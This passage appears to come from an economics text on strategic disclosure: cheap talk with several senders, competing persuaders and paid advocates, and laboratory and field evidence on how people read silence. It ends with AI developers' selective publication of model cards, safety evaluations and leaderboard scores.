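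Battaglini (1999), an earlier draft, tests these equilibria by supposing that each expert has a small chance of observing the wrong state. The equilibria with several issues survive, but fully revealing equilibria about a single number do not, because they depend on how the receiver responds when reports that should always match differ. For example, if officials sometimes misjudge how much a project needs, the lower of two requests may be a mistake.

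The draft's example is the 1977 US House of Representatives debate over the Clean Air Act. Supporters of tighter rules presented evidence about health and the environment, and opponents talked about unemployment in the car industry. The example fits the theory only loosely, since in the simplest version of the model the House would have asked each side about the subject the other side had raised.

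Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, object that budgets have limits. Suppose the minister has a fixed sum to divide among schools, the army and hospitals. If the general says that schools need 80% and the union says that the army needs 30%, at least one of them has lied, but the minister can't tell which. She has to respond in a way that gives neither a reason to lie.

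She could respond by giving everything to hospitals. If the union cares only about schools and the general only about the army, this is the worst outcome for both. But suppose the general would rather fund hospitals than schools. His worst outcome is then for schools to get everything, which is the union's best. If the union says that schools need everything and the general says they need nothing, no response deters both from lying. Any money for schools rewards the union if it lied, and any money for hospitals or the army rewards the general if he lied.

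Ambrus and Takahashi prove that full revelation is possible for arbitrarily large biases only if some outcome in the set of possible states is worst for both senders in this sense. Full revelation is always possible when the biases are small enough compared with the range of states.

They also doubt that a receiver would react so drastically to a slight disagreement between the reports. If she must choose something close to both reports when they nearly match, full revelation can become impossible even with tiny biases. This happens, for example, when there are two issues, the set of possible states has a smooth edge and the biases point in different directions. Under mild conditions, some information still gets through however large the biases are, unless they are directly opposed.

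If there is only one sender, communicating about several issues may not help the receiver learn more. According to Ambrus and Takahashi, Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin showed in 2007 that in a range of such cases, even the most informative equilibrium reveals almost nothing when the sender's bias is very large.

### Competing through the choice of tests

Suppose the Bayesian persuasion example also has a defence lawyer, who wants as few convictions as possible and can order tests too. He adds one that clears the 300 innocent people whom the judge would convict on the prosecutor's test alone. The judge now learns the truth in every case, and her payoff rises from 0.7 to 1.

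Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competing senders never reveal less than they would if they colluded, provided the situation is *Blackwell-connected*. This means that each sender, whatever the others reveal, can add exactly enough information to reach any more informative outcome that the senders could produce together. If collusion revealed more, at least one sender would prefer the colluding outcome and could produce it alone by supplying the missing information. The proof assumes that senders choose their tests at the same time, at no cost and without randomizing.

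The condition fails when each firm can test only its own product. In their example, two firms each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if it is more than 50% likely to work well for them. Each firm decides whether to let patients find out if its own drug works for them.

| | Firm 2 reveals nothing | Firm 2 reveals |
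|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 reveals nothing** | 25% each | Firm 1: 40%, Firm 2: 20% |
| **Firm 1 reveals** | Firm 1: 20%, Firm 2: 40% | 34% each |

Each firm sells more by revealing nothing, whatever the other does. When neither reveals anything, they sell to 50% of patients in total. If they colluded, both would reveal and they would sell to 68%, so competition leaves patients less informed in this example. If each firm could also test the other's drug, it would do so, and full revelation would be an equilibrium.

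Senders can also reveal everything even when none of them wants to. Suppose the judge hears from two prosecutors, and each orders a test that reveals whether the defendant is guilty. Only the 30% of defendants who are guilty are convicted, but neither prosecutor can change this by ordering a weaker test, because the other's test still reveals everything. Both would prefer the equilibrium in which 60% are convicted. Gentzkow and Kamenica therefore focus on how the least informative equilibria change as senders are added or their interests diverge. If all senders have the same tests available and the condition holds, neither change can make these equilibria less informative.

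Even when competition is never less informative, some receivers may not gain from it, because it may reveal different facts that are less useful to them. Suppose two firms can each reveal how effective a type of drug is, what side effects it has, or both. Their payoffs are as follows.

| What patients learn | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effectiveness | 9 | 1 | 10 |
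| Side effects | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Both | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Colluding firms would reveal only effectiveness. Competing firms can't sustain this, because Firm 2 gains by also revealing the side effects. They can instead settle on revealing only the side effects, since neither firm gains by revealing more. A patient whose decision depends only on effectiveness would then be better off if the firms colluded, even though each firm can reveal every fact.

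Competition also works differently when buyers have to search for information. In *Competitive Information Disclosure in Search Markets*, Board and Lu (2015) find that sellers who can track what a buyer has learned, for example through cookies, may reveal only as much as a monopolist would. If buyers are anonymous, there is an equilibrium in which sellers reveal everything as the search cost approaches zero. In *Attraction versus Persuasion*, by Au and Whitmeyer (2018), firms advertise how much consumers will learn from a visit. They offer full information if expected quality is high enough or competition is strong enough, and otherwise choose at random how much to offer.

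### Why two advocates can cost less than one neutral investigator

So far, evidence has been free or cheap to obtain, but often someone has to be paid to look for it. Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) explains why a decision maker may want to pay two people to argue for opposite causes. The example below uses the model as restated in *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003).

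A council can raise a speed limit, lower it or leave it alone. A case for raising it exists with probability 1/2, and a case for lowering it exists independently with probability 1/2. Each search for one of these cases costs an investigator $3,000 of effort and finds the case half the time if it exists, so each search succeeds with probability 1/4. The council changes the limit if it sees evidence for only one side, and leaves it alone if it sees evidence for both or neither.

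The council can't write a contract that ties payment to effort or evidence, because it couldn't prove either to a court, so it can tie payment only to its own decision.

Suppose the council hires one advocate for each change and pays him only if it makes that change. An advocate who searches wins when he finds evidence and his opponent doesn't, which has probability 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. A reward of $16,000 gives him $3,000 on average, just enough to cover his effort. Together, the two advocates cost the council $6,000 on average.

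Now suppose the council hires one neutral investigator to look for evidence on both sides and pays her if it changes the limit in either direction. Once she has found evidence for one side, finding evidence for the other would lose her the reward. To get her to search for both, the council has to offer her $24,000 if the limit changes. She earns this with probability 3/8, so the council pays her $9,000 on average, which is $3,000 more than the cost of her effort.

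If each search succeeded with probability 0.4, the neutral investigator would cost $18,000 and the advocates would still cost only $6,000. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no reward based on the decision would make the investigator do both searches, because the second would be at least as likely to undo a change in the decision as to bring one about.

This advantage depends on what the council can pay for. If it could pay for evidence directly, it could get the neutral investigator to search for both sides by offering $12,000 for each piece, at an average cost of $6,000. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that depend on the information provided. It finds that hiring partisans costs less than hiring impartial agents, especially when they act as advocates.

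Advocates may also hide what they find. Suppose that in 400 such decisions, the advocate for a higher limit finds evidence for raising it 100 times, and in 20 of these he also finds evidence for lowering it, which he hides. His opponent has a 1/2 chance of finding that evidence herself, so she misses it in 10 cases, and the council raises the limit when it should have left it alone.

Replacing him with the neutral investigator would not solve the problem if her pay still depended on a change. When she found evidence for both sides, she would hide one piece and collect the reward. The council could then lower her reward to $16,000, because a second discovery would no longer cost her the reward. The council would still pay her $7,000 on average, and in one decision in 16 it would make a change that the full evidence didn't support.

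An opponent can also discourage an advocate from searching. If nobody were looking for the other case, $12,000 would be enough to make him search. With an opponent, the same reward is worth only $2,250 to him on average, so he doesn't search. Dewatripont and Tirole's council would raise the reward, but not every decision maker can promise such payments. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, study decision makers who make no such promises, and caution against relying on intuition about how an opponent affects the incentive to look for evidence.

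### What an unanswered case is worth

Suppose the council hears from one advocate, who shows it a genuine case for raising the limit. If nobody has looked for a case for lowering it, the probability that one exists is still 1/2, because his evidence bears only on his own side. If he instead searches and shows nothing, the probability that there is a case for raising the limit falls from 1/2 to 1/3, because he would have shown any evidence he found.

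An opponent's silence is informative for the same reason. If she would find an existing case with probability q, and would show it, the probability that one exists after she has searched and shown nothing is

1/2 × (1 − q) / (1 − q/2).

| Her chance of finding an existing case | Probability that one exists after her silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |

The council can therefore infer little from the silence of an opponent who lacked the money, time or access to investigate. It can infer nothing if she would have hidden the evidence even after finding it, for instance because she fears what the other side would reveal in reply.

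Her silence may also reflect how the council pays her. Beniers and colleagues consider two advocates who can each see what the other has found and then search again. Once the first advocate has shown a case for raising the limit, his opponent can at most persuade the council to leave it unchanged, and if she earns nothing for that, she stops looking. To get a rebuttal, the council has to pay her for preserving the status quo. If both advocates search at the same time, this means paying them more than their effort costs. The council can avoid the extra expense by having them search in turn and setting the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first found, but the decision then takes longer or rests on less investigation.

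## How people respond to silence and to claims in experiments and markets

The models mostly assume that receivers reason correctly and that senders expect them to. Economists have tested both assumptions by paying people to play these games and by studying markets in which sellers choose what to reveal.

### A secret number from 1 to 5

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, ran a game with the same structure as the five-grade example. Their 324 subjects, most of them undergraduates, played 45 rounds each. In each round a computer randomly paired a sender with a receiver and showed the sender a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. He could report the number or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number. She earned more the closer her guess was, and he earned more the higher it was. He lost 29 points if she guessed 1, but earned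 17 if she guessed 2 and 57 if she guessed 3.

If unraveling works, senders report every number above 1 and receivers guess 1 after silence. The researchers ran three versions of the game. In two of them, players learned nothing after a round unless the sender had reported his number. In the third, they saw the number, the guess and their own earnings after every round.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
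|---|---|---|---|
| 1s reported | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 2s reported | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| 3s reported | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| 4s reported | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| 5s reported | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average number hidden | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Overall, senders reported more than 90% of 4s and 5s, 44.5% of 2s and 11.0% of 1s. Unraveling started at the top, as theory predicts, but stopped before it reached 2. Receivers knew that silence was bad news, since they guessed well below the average of 3. But without feedback their guesses were still about half a point too high, which made it profitable to hide a 2.

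Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. In an extra task, 57 receivers responded to silence with stakes ten times higher. They earned 9.3% less than the best available guess would have earned them, compared with 10.5% less in the ordinary rounds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Senders' losses, however, fell from 5.5% to 3.4% when the stakes rose.

Feedback after each round helped. Receivers who learned that they had guessed too high guessed lower the next time they met silence. In the last 15 rounds with feedback, they guessed 1.50 on average when the hidden numbers averaged 1.46, while receivers without feedback still guessed about half a point too high. Jin and colleagues conclude that play with feedback converged to the predicted outcome. Senders converged more slowly than receivers. In the last five rounds, when their number was 2, they still hid it 12 times out of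 36.

Two other kinds of experience had much less effect. Players who switched between the two roles without feedback behaved like those who never switched. The researchers also showed some players how often senders in their session had reported each number. These players' guesses after silence didn't fall, even though the figures were enough to work out the average hidden number. A consumer agency that published similar statistics about an industry might likewise fail to make consumers more skeptical of companies that stay silent.

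### What the players believed

After the 45 rounds, the researchers asked players what they thought the other side had done. Senders were accurate. In the fixed-role version, they thought receivers guessed 2.27 after silence, and the true average was 2.24. More than 85% of senders' decisions made sense given these beliefs, so senders who hid a 2 generally understood the effect of hiding it.

Receivers knew that senders almost never reported a 1, but they underestimated how often senders reported higher numbers. Without feedback, they thought that senders reported about 27% of 2s, when the true figure was 42%. This mistake alone hardly matters, because if the rates for the other numbers are correct, it raises the guess that Bayes' rule gives only from 1.71 to 1.73. Underestimating how often senders report 3s matters more, because it leads receivers to think that silent senders often have a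 3.

Many players who looked naive as receivers looked sophisticated as senders. The sender's problem is easier because he knows his number and only has to predict one guess, whereas the receiver has to imagine each number he might have and what he would do with it. Economists call the receiver's task *contingent reasoning*, and people also find it difficult in other settings, such as voting games.

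Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, tried to make silence easier to interpret. They gave some senders two secret numbers instead of one, and let them report both, either or neither. A receiver who sees one number and a blank can compare them, and might then ask why the sender left one out. Other experiments had found that people reason better when the presentation of a problem draws attention to every case.

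As hoped, senders with two numbers reported more of their 1s and 2s, 33.4% compared with 16.5% when they had only one number. They expected receivers to be more suspicious of a blank, but receivers weren't. Whether senders had one number or two, receivers guessed close to 3 for a number they couldn't see, as if they learned almost nothing from silence. Senders therefore disclosed more because they overestimated how suspicious receivers would be, and they might disclose less if they found out.

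Naive receivers can't fully explain why senders hide numbers. Farina and Leccese cite a 2015 experiment by Volker Benndorf, Dorothea Kübler and Hans-Theo Normann in which a computer played the receiver, so no receiver could be naive, and unraveling was still incomplete. The number of reasoning steps may also matter, since senders with little commitment came much closer to full disclosure in the two-state experiment of Fréchette and colleagues.

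### A model of partial naivety

Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed the best-known model of this mistake, *cursed equilibrium*, in 2005. A cursed player correctly predicts how often others take each action, but underestimates how much their actions depend on what they know. In a disclosure game, she knows how many senders stay silent but doesn't fully connect their silence to the private numbers they hold.

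A parameter χ, between 0 and 1, measures the mistake. After silence, her probability for each number is χ times its prior probability plus 1 − χ times its correct posterior probability. With the numbers 1 to 5, her guess is therefore

3χ + (1 − χ) × (average number that senders hide).

At χ = 0 this is the standard model, and at χ = 1 she learns nothing from silence. Suppose χ is 0.4 and senders hide 1s and 2s, which average 1.5. She guesses 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 2.1, so a sender with a 2 does better by hiding it, and a sender with a 3 does better by reporting it. This is an equilibrium for any χ from 1/3 to 1. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium if χ is at most 1/2, so moderate naivety, with χ between 1/3 and 1/2, may or may not stop unraveling.

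The averages in the table above correspond to a χ of 0.40 in both versions without feedback and 0.16 in the version with feedback. In further sessions with ten numbers instead of five, the same calculation gives 0.28. The receivers in Farina and Leccese's experiment must have had a χ close to 1. So a value of χ describes how people behave in one setting, and we can't apply it to another game with much confidence.

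The model also predicts receivers' beliefs less well than their guesses. In the model, a receiver with a χ of 0.4 thinks that senders report about a third of 1s and half of 2s. Receivers in the fixed-role version said that senders report almost no 1s and 27% of 2s. They were too optimistic about silence by roughly the amount the model allows, but apparently for a different reason. But nobody paid them for accurate answers to the questions about beliefs, and they may not have thought hard about them.

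Eyster and Rabin's definition suits games in which players move at the same time. Shani Cohen and Shengwu Li have since extended it to games in which players take turns, as have Meng-Jhang Fong, Po-Hsuan Lin and Thomas Palfrey in separate work.

### True reports that are hard to read

A sender who is legally required to disclose facts may still be able to make them hard to work out. Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) studied this in *Complex Disclosure* with 294 subjects over 30 rounds. The sender had to report a number from 1 to 10 truthfully, but chose how many figures the report contained, from 1 to 20. A computer then generated that many positive and negative figures that added up to the number, and the receiver had 60 seconds to guess it.

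The unraveling argument applies here too, because a sender with good news has an incentive to make it easy to read. Senders with very good news mostly did so, using five figures or fewer for more than 72% of 9s and 10s. They used 15 or more for over 72% of 1s and 2s, but they also used long reports for many middling numbers. The numbers behind long reports averaged 3.7, while receivers' guesses averaged 4.2. Players got feedback after every round, and receivers' mistakes shrank, but long reports remained profitable.

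This time receivers were not naive about senders' motives. When asked afterwards, they predicted quite accurately how long senders would make the report for each number. But many were overconfident about their arithmetic. In a test with four sums of 20 figures, 34% of subjects got all four right, but 42% thought they had.

Suppose a receiver adds up a long report and gets 7. Long reports usually hide low totals, so if she often makes mistakes, the true total may well be lower, and she should guess less than 7. If she trusts her arithmetic, she guesses 7. Her errors don't cancel out, because most of the true totals are near the bottom of the scale, where a guess has more room to be too high than too low.

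In an earlier version of their paper, Jin and colleagues found that overconfidence and naivety fit participants' guesses about equally well, so they used participants' stated beliefs to choose between them. In the published version, *Complex Disclosure* (2021), they say only that either could be causing the mistakes.

### Claims that nobody can check

In disclosure experiments, people usually learn less than theory predicts. In cheap-talk experiments, they learn more.

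Dickhaut and colleagues (1995) ran an early test of Crawford and Sobel's model in *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*. Senders learned which of four states was true and could name one state or a run of neighbouring ones. Receivers matched their action to the state less often as the two sides' preferences moved apart, as the model predicts. Cai and Wang (2006) used five states in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* and found the same pattern, but senders revealed more, and receivers relied on messages more, than they would in any equilibrium. Messages were informative even when the only equilibrium was babbling. Minozzi and Woon (2025) review 25 years of such experiments in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*. They find support for the prediction that senders convey less information as preferences diverge,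 but little or none for the specific messages and actions the theory predicts.

Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, report an experiment with 118 subjects in Taiwan. The sender knew a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message about it to the receiver, who then chose a number. The sender wanted the receiver's choice to exceed the true number by a known bias of 0, 1 or 2. With no bias, senders told the truth in 237 of 245 cases. With a bias they exaggerated, but they rarely said "5" when the number was 1 or 2. Receivers who saw a 5 chose 3.4 on average. If messages had carried no information, they should have chosen 3.

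Given how senders behaved, the best response to a message of 5 was 4, whether the bias was 1 or 2. These receivers trusted messages more than they would have in a babbling equilibrium, but less than they should have.

Many researchers explain this behaviour with *level-k* models, in which people think only a few steps ahead. A level-0 sender tells the truth, and a level-0 receiver believes him. A level-1 sender assumes the receiver is level 0, so he adds his bias to the number. A level-1 receiver expects this and discounts the message, a level-2 sender exaggerates further to compensate, and so on. If the number is 2 and the bias is 1, senders of levels 0 to 3 say 2, 3, 4 and 5. As long as most senders stop after one or two steps, those with higher numbers still tend to send higher messages. Hsieh and Wang classified 12–14% of senders as level 0. They classified 39% as level 1 in the game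 with five numbers, but only 25% in a simpler game with three numbers, where behaviour was closer to equilibrium.

A dislike of lying could produce similar results, as in Kartik's model of lying costs. In a 2005 experiment by Uri Gneezy, senders lied more often when they had more to gain or when the receiver had less to lose. In a 2009 experiment by Santiago Sánchez-Pagés and Marc Vorsatz, some senders gave up money to stay silent when they could have told the truth or lied for free.

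People seem to start from the literal meaning of a message and adjust too little, which would connect these results to the disclosure experiments. Silence has no literal content, so receivers who start there guess too high when a sender says nothing, and senders hide more as a result. When a sender does make a claim, the same receivers start by taking it as true, and if enough senders also start from literal meaning, claims become worth listening to.

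Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether people respond to claims sensibly. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, summarise field studies with a *persuasion rate*, the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and would not have acted without it. In a 1998 election in New Haven, door-to-door canvassing raised turnout from 44.8% to 47.2%. Canvassers reached only 27% of the households on their list, and about 45% of people would have voted anyway, so the persuasion rate was about 16%. By contrast, many advertising experiments found no detectable effect on sales. Responding to a message doesn't show that a person is naive, since rational receivers respond to messages too.

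### Labels, grades, films and rankings

Sellers in real markets withhold a lot of information. Jin and colleagues note that most restaurants don't post their hygiene grades unless they have to, even when the city sends them a card to put on the door. But field studies have to separate buyers' naivety from the other reasons for sellers' silence, and few do so completely.

Alan Mathios (2000) used sales records from 20 supermarkets in New York to study salad dressings before and after US law made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the fattier ones didn't. Fat content varied widely among the unlabelled dressings, so unraveling had stopped partway. Once all dressings had labels, the fattiest lost a significant share of the market.

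If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled dressings, the labels would not have reduced these products' sales. But the result doesn't prove that shoppers were naive. Even if they had correctly estimated the average fat content of unlabelled dressings, the labels would have shown them which ones were above that average, and those would still have lost sales. A fall in sales for the previously unlabelled dressings as a group would be better evidence of naivety, though labels might also make shoppers think more about fat.

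**Restaurants.** In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores then rose, restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to their hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader showed that the last result doesn't hold up. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the cards arrived, and admissions fell by similar amounts in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. So there is evidence that diners used the new information, but not that the cards made them healthier.

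**Films.** Studios sometimes release films without showing them to critics first, and these films tend to be worse than average. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (2012) studied 1,303 widely released films and found that those withheld from critics earned 10–30% more at the US box office than their other characteristics would predict. This is the most direct field evidence of naivety among these studies, because audiences who understood the practice would stay away. Previews cost studios very little, so cost is unlikely to explain the silence. However, studios may choose to withhold films whose fans don't care about reviews.

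**Business schools.** Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith (2015) looked at which rankings 240 MBA programmes displayed on their websites. Middle-ranked schools were the most likely to display theirs and top schools the least. Harbaugh and To's model, in which makers leave good news unsaid, can explain why the best schools stay quiet, while naivety among applicants can't. Schools that displayed a ranking often made it vaguer to look better. For instance, a school ranked 47th might call itself "top 50". A skeptical applicant would assume it was 50th, so the school must expect its applicants either to be less skeptical or not to care about the difference between 47th and 50th.

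Some sellers rely on customers' inattention, which is a different mistake from misreading silence. Customers on eBay, for example, respond less to shipping costs when sellers list them separately from the price, even though the costs are visible.

People in markets can also learn, as players did when they got feedback. According to Farina and Leccese, a 2020 study by Thomas Bourveau, Matthias Breuer and Robert Stoumbos of American streetcar companies in the 1890s found that learning increased disclosure.

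### When a duty to disclose helps

When buyers overestimate the quality of products whose sellers stay silent, a law that requires disclosure can help them, but how much it helps depends on what they do with the information.

Suppose a city has 100 restaurants, 20 of each hygiene grade from 1 to 5, and a diner values eating at home as much as eating at a grade 2 restaurant. She has a χ of 0.4, so if restaurants of grades 1 and 2 post nothing, she takes their average grade to be 2.1 and eats there. A law that made every restaurant post its grade would keep her out of the 20 worst, for a gain of 1 each time. It would also make 40 more restaurants post, so the law is worth having if posting costs less than 0.5 per restaurant. A fully skeptical diner would avoid the worst restaurants even without the law.

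If a diner's naivety only made her pay too much, the law would just move money from restaurants to diners. A city might still want that, but it would have to weigh the transfer against the cost of posting.

To decide whether disclosure should be mandatory, Jin and colleagues suggest looking at how soon buyers discover what the seller left unsaid. Voluntary disclosure may work well enough for cereal, because someone who buys it every week soon learns whether it stays crunchy. They think a mandate may be necessary when buyers can't check for themselves, as with the fat in a dressing or the cleanliness of a kitchen, or when they buy too rarely to learn from their mistakes, as with houses and cars. This is a reasonable extrapolation, but the experiment only compared feedback after every round with no feedback, and Jin and colleagues caution that the size of the effect may not carry over to real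 markets.

Buyers' naivety is one reason to mandate disclosure. Another is that every seller may have the same thing to hide, like the heater makers who all know about the gas. But a mandate can still discourage sellers from testing their products, as in Matthews and Postlewaite's model.

The complexity experiment suggests that a mandate also has to control the form of the disclosure. In 2014 General Electric's annual filing ran to 257 pages. A filing may be long because the business is complicated, but a company can also use length to hide bad news. The University of South Florida's *Complex disclosures can backfire, even for sophisticated investors* (2026) reports research in which investors rationally ignore disclosures that are too complicated. In 2015 US regulators replaced overlapping mortgage disclosure requirements with two standard forms.

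Even a clear disclosure form covers only what the law requires firms to report. Jin and colleagues cite evidence that firms shift effort towards the qualities they must report and neglect the rest, and that some improve the reported figure without improving what it measures.

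## AI companies that choose what to publish

A company that builds AI models knows much more about them than its customers or the public do. It usually publishes some of what it knows in a *model card* or *system card*, a document released alongside a model to describe what the model can do, which dangers the company tested for and what safeguards it added. Developers have mostly decided for themselves what these cards include, so they are in much the same position as the maker who can show his certificate or stay silent. If unraveling worked in this industry, only the developer with the worst safety record would disclose nothing.

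### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 developers a point for each of 100 items they disclosed, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) noted that a model can perform well even if its developer scores badly.

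Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. Only nine of the 100 items are unchanged from 2024, 55 are new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. They also added four companies, which scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49.

Some companies withdrew information. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also became less willing to submit transparency reports. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers contacted in 2024 submitted one, compared with 30% in 2025. Of those that declined, one said it wasn't an AI developer, one said this kind of transparency didn't suit a company that sells to businesses, and one said it was too busy.

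The ranking looks only a little like unraveling. IBM stood out at the top, but the largest developers didn't follow. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the industry body Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to seek a high one. In the five-grade example, each maker who proved a higher grade got a higher price. A developer whose customers would pay no more for a fuller card doesn't have that reason to move up.

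The three companies with the highest scores sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy. But companies that wrote their own reports also scored considerably higher, so the scores partly measure effort.

Developers disclose even less about *agents*, systems that use a model to carry out tasks such as browsing the web or buying tickets. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 leading agents, based on public information up to the end of 2025. Only four had a system card of their own. Developers published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30, and no results from outside testers for 23. They said much more about what their agents could do. Senders who reveal good news and withhold the rest would produce this pattern, but so would developers who had tested their agents' abilities and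 not the dangers.

AI companies sometimes publish a model's system card late or not at all. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card. Both companies had promised the White House that they would publish reports on all significant new models. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* notes that some people read the promise as leaving the timing open, so Google may not have broken it. But until Google published the results, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had run the tests.

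### What a missing result could mean

With AI models, readers often don't know whether the developer has anything to disclose. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) compared what developers had published about dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for both, and Amazon said it had done a little testing of its Nova models, but neither shared its results. Most other developers apparently hadn't run such tests. A reader who looked only for published results would have found none from any of these companies, whether or not they had run tests.

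Missing test results should not all affect a reader's beliefs in the same way. Suppose that 20 of 100 models are dangerous, that developers test half of the dangerous models and half of the harmless ones, and that a test always shows whether a model is dangerous. Developers hide all 10 bad results. They publish 36 of the 40 good ones and keep the other four private to protect trade secrets.

| What the reader knows | Models in this position | Chance that such a model is dangerous |
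|---|---|---|
| The developer ran no test | 50 | 20% |
| The developer has published nothing | 64 | 31% |
| The developer ran a test and has not published the result | 14 | 71% |

If a developer says it tested a model but doesn't publish the result, readers can't explain the omission by supposing that it has no result. A developer that expected readers to reason this way would either publish the result or not mention the test. Meta and Amazon mentioned their tests without giving the results, so they may have expected readers to find the mention alone reassuring.

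The four good results in the example stay private because disclosure has a downside, which can be large for AI developers. Details of a model's design help competitors, and six of the 13 companies in the transparency index, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model itself. Details of a successful test for weapons knowledge might help somebody build the weapon. A developer with a good safety record may therefore withhold the same information as one with a bad record.

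Developers' disclosures also reach other audiences. Training data is one of the subjects they disclose least about. A list of sources would help researchers, but also authors who want to sue for copyright infringement, and Anthropic settled one such lawsuit for $1.5 billion. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that a developer may rationally break a disclosure law if the penalty is smaller than the liability it would risk by complying. Like the firm that stays silent to avoid attracting a rival, a developer can have reasons for hiding its data that are unrelated to the danger of its models.

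The worst case is also harder to identify when a developer has several audiences. Suppose a developer doesn't report how well its model finds flaws in software. Customers who want the model for security work would like a high score, and a regulator worried about hacking would like a low one. A reader who can't tell which audience the developer had in mind is in the same position as the mayor who doesn't know whether her consultant wants a large bridge or a small one.

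### The best of 27 scores

When developers do publish results, they may have chosen them from a larger set. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users to compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The press and the industry follow the ranking closely. Using data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models, Singh and colleagues found that some developers tested many versions of a model in private and then published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

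This inflates a score more when the scores are noisier. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good and the random errors in their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will then be about 20 points too high on average. Readers didn't know the number of versions, so they couldn't subtract the 20 points the way the evaluator does in the model of Di Tillio and colleagues.

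Arena's *Our response* disputes both the size of the effect and the charge of secrecy. Arena calculates that after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, a score would be only about 11 points too high. It dismisses an estimate of more than 100 points as the product of a simulation whose noise level the researchers chose arbitrarily. It adds that the error shrinks as the released model collects more votes. In its example, an excess of 20 points after 2,000 votes would fall to about 10 after 2,000 more.

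Arena adds that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It also defends the practice, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. If the versions really differ in quality and the developer releases the best one, that version's high score is partly deserved. The software developer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first replies avoided the main point, which is that developers can try dozens of versions and publish only the best score. New votes on the winning version correct its score, but readers still don't learn how the others did.

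A developer can also train a model for the test. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, and its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replies that the related test has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result is weak evidence about votes from real users.

Arena has promised that if a developer tests more than ten versions at once, the site will mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes come in. Readers will then know that the developer had many scores to choose from. Singh and colleagues want a stricter rule that would make every score public and let nobody withdraw one.

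### Why a low score proves little

Even a complete set of test results may not show whether a model is dangerous, because a test can prove only a minimum level of ability. A model that explains how to make a pathogen has that knowledge, but a model that fails might have succeeded if the testers had given it more tools or attempts.

A developer that wants to reassure the public has to prove an upper limit on how dangerous its model is. In Mathis's analysis, low test scores are useless as proof of this, because the developer of a dangerous model can match a harmless model's scores by testing less thoroughly.

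Stein-Perlman gives examples of how much the testing method can affect a model's score. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. Anthropic measured 0.21 for one of its models on a set of research tasks, while METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had obtained 0.51 from the same model on the same tasks. Anthropic said the two figures were not directly comparable.

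He complains mainly that developers publish results without explaining how they support a conclusion. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model matched or beat human experts on several biology tests, and concluded that the model was close to being able to meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, but was not there yet. It didn't say what score would have led it to the opposite conclusion. Google DeepMind reported results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison.

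If a developer would call its model safe whether it scored 40% or 90%, readers learn nothing from that conclusion, although an expert might learn a great deal from the score itself. Developers could easily fix this by stating in advance what result would change their minds.

One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post defended Anthropic's demanding thresholds, arguing that tests can overstate what a model can do in practice because they rarely require it to remember anything for long. If he is right, a high score on a biology test doesn't prove that the model is dangerous either, so readers need the developer's reasoning even more.

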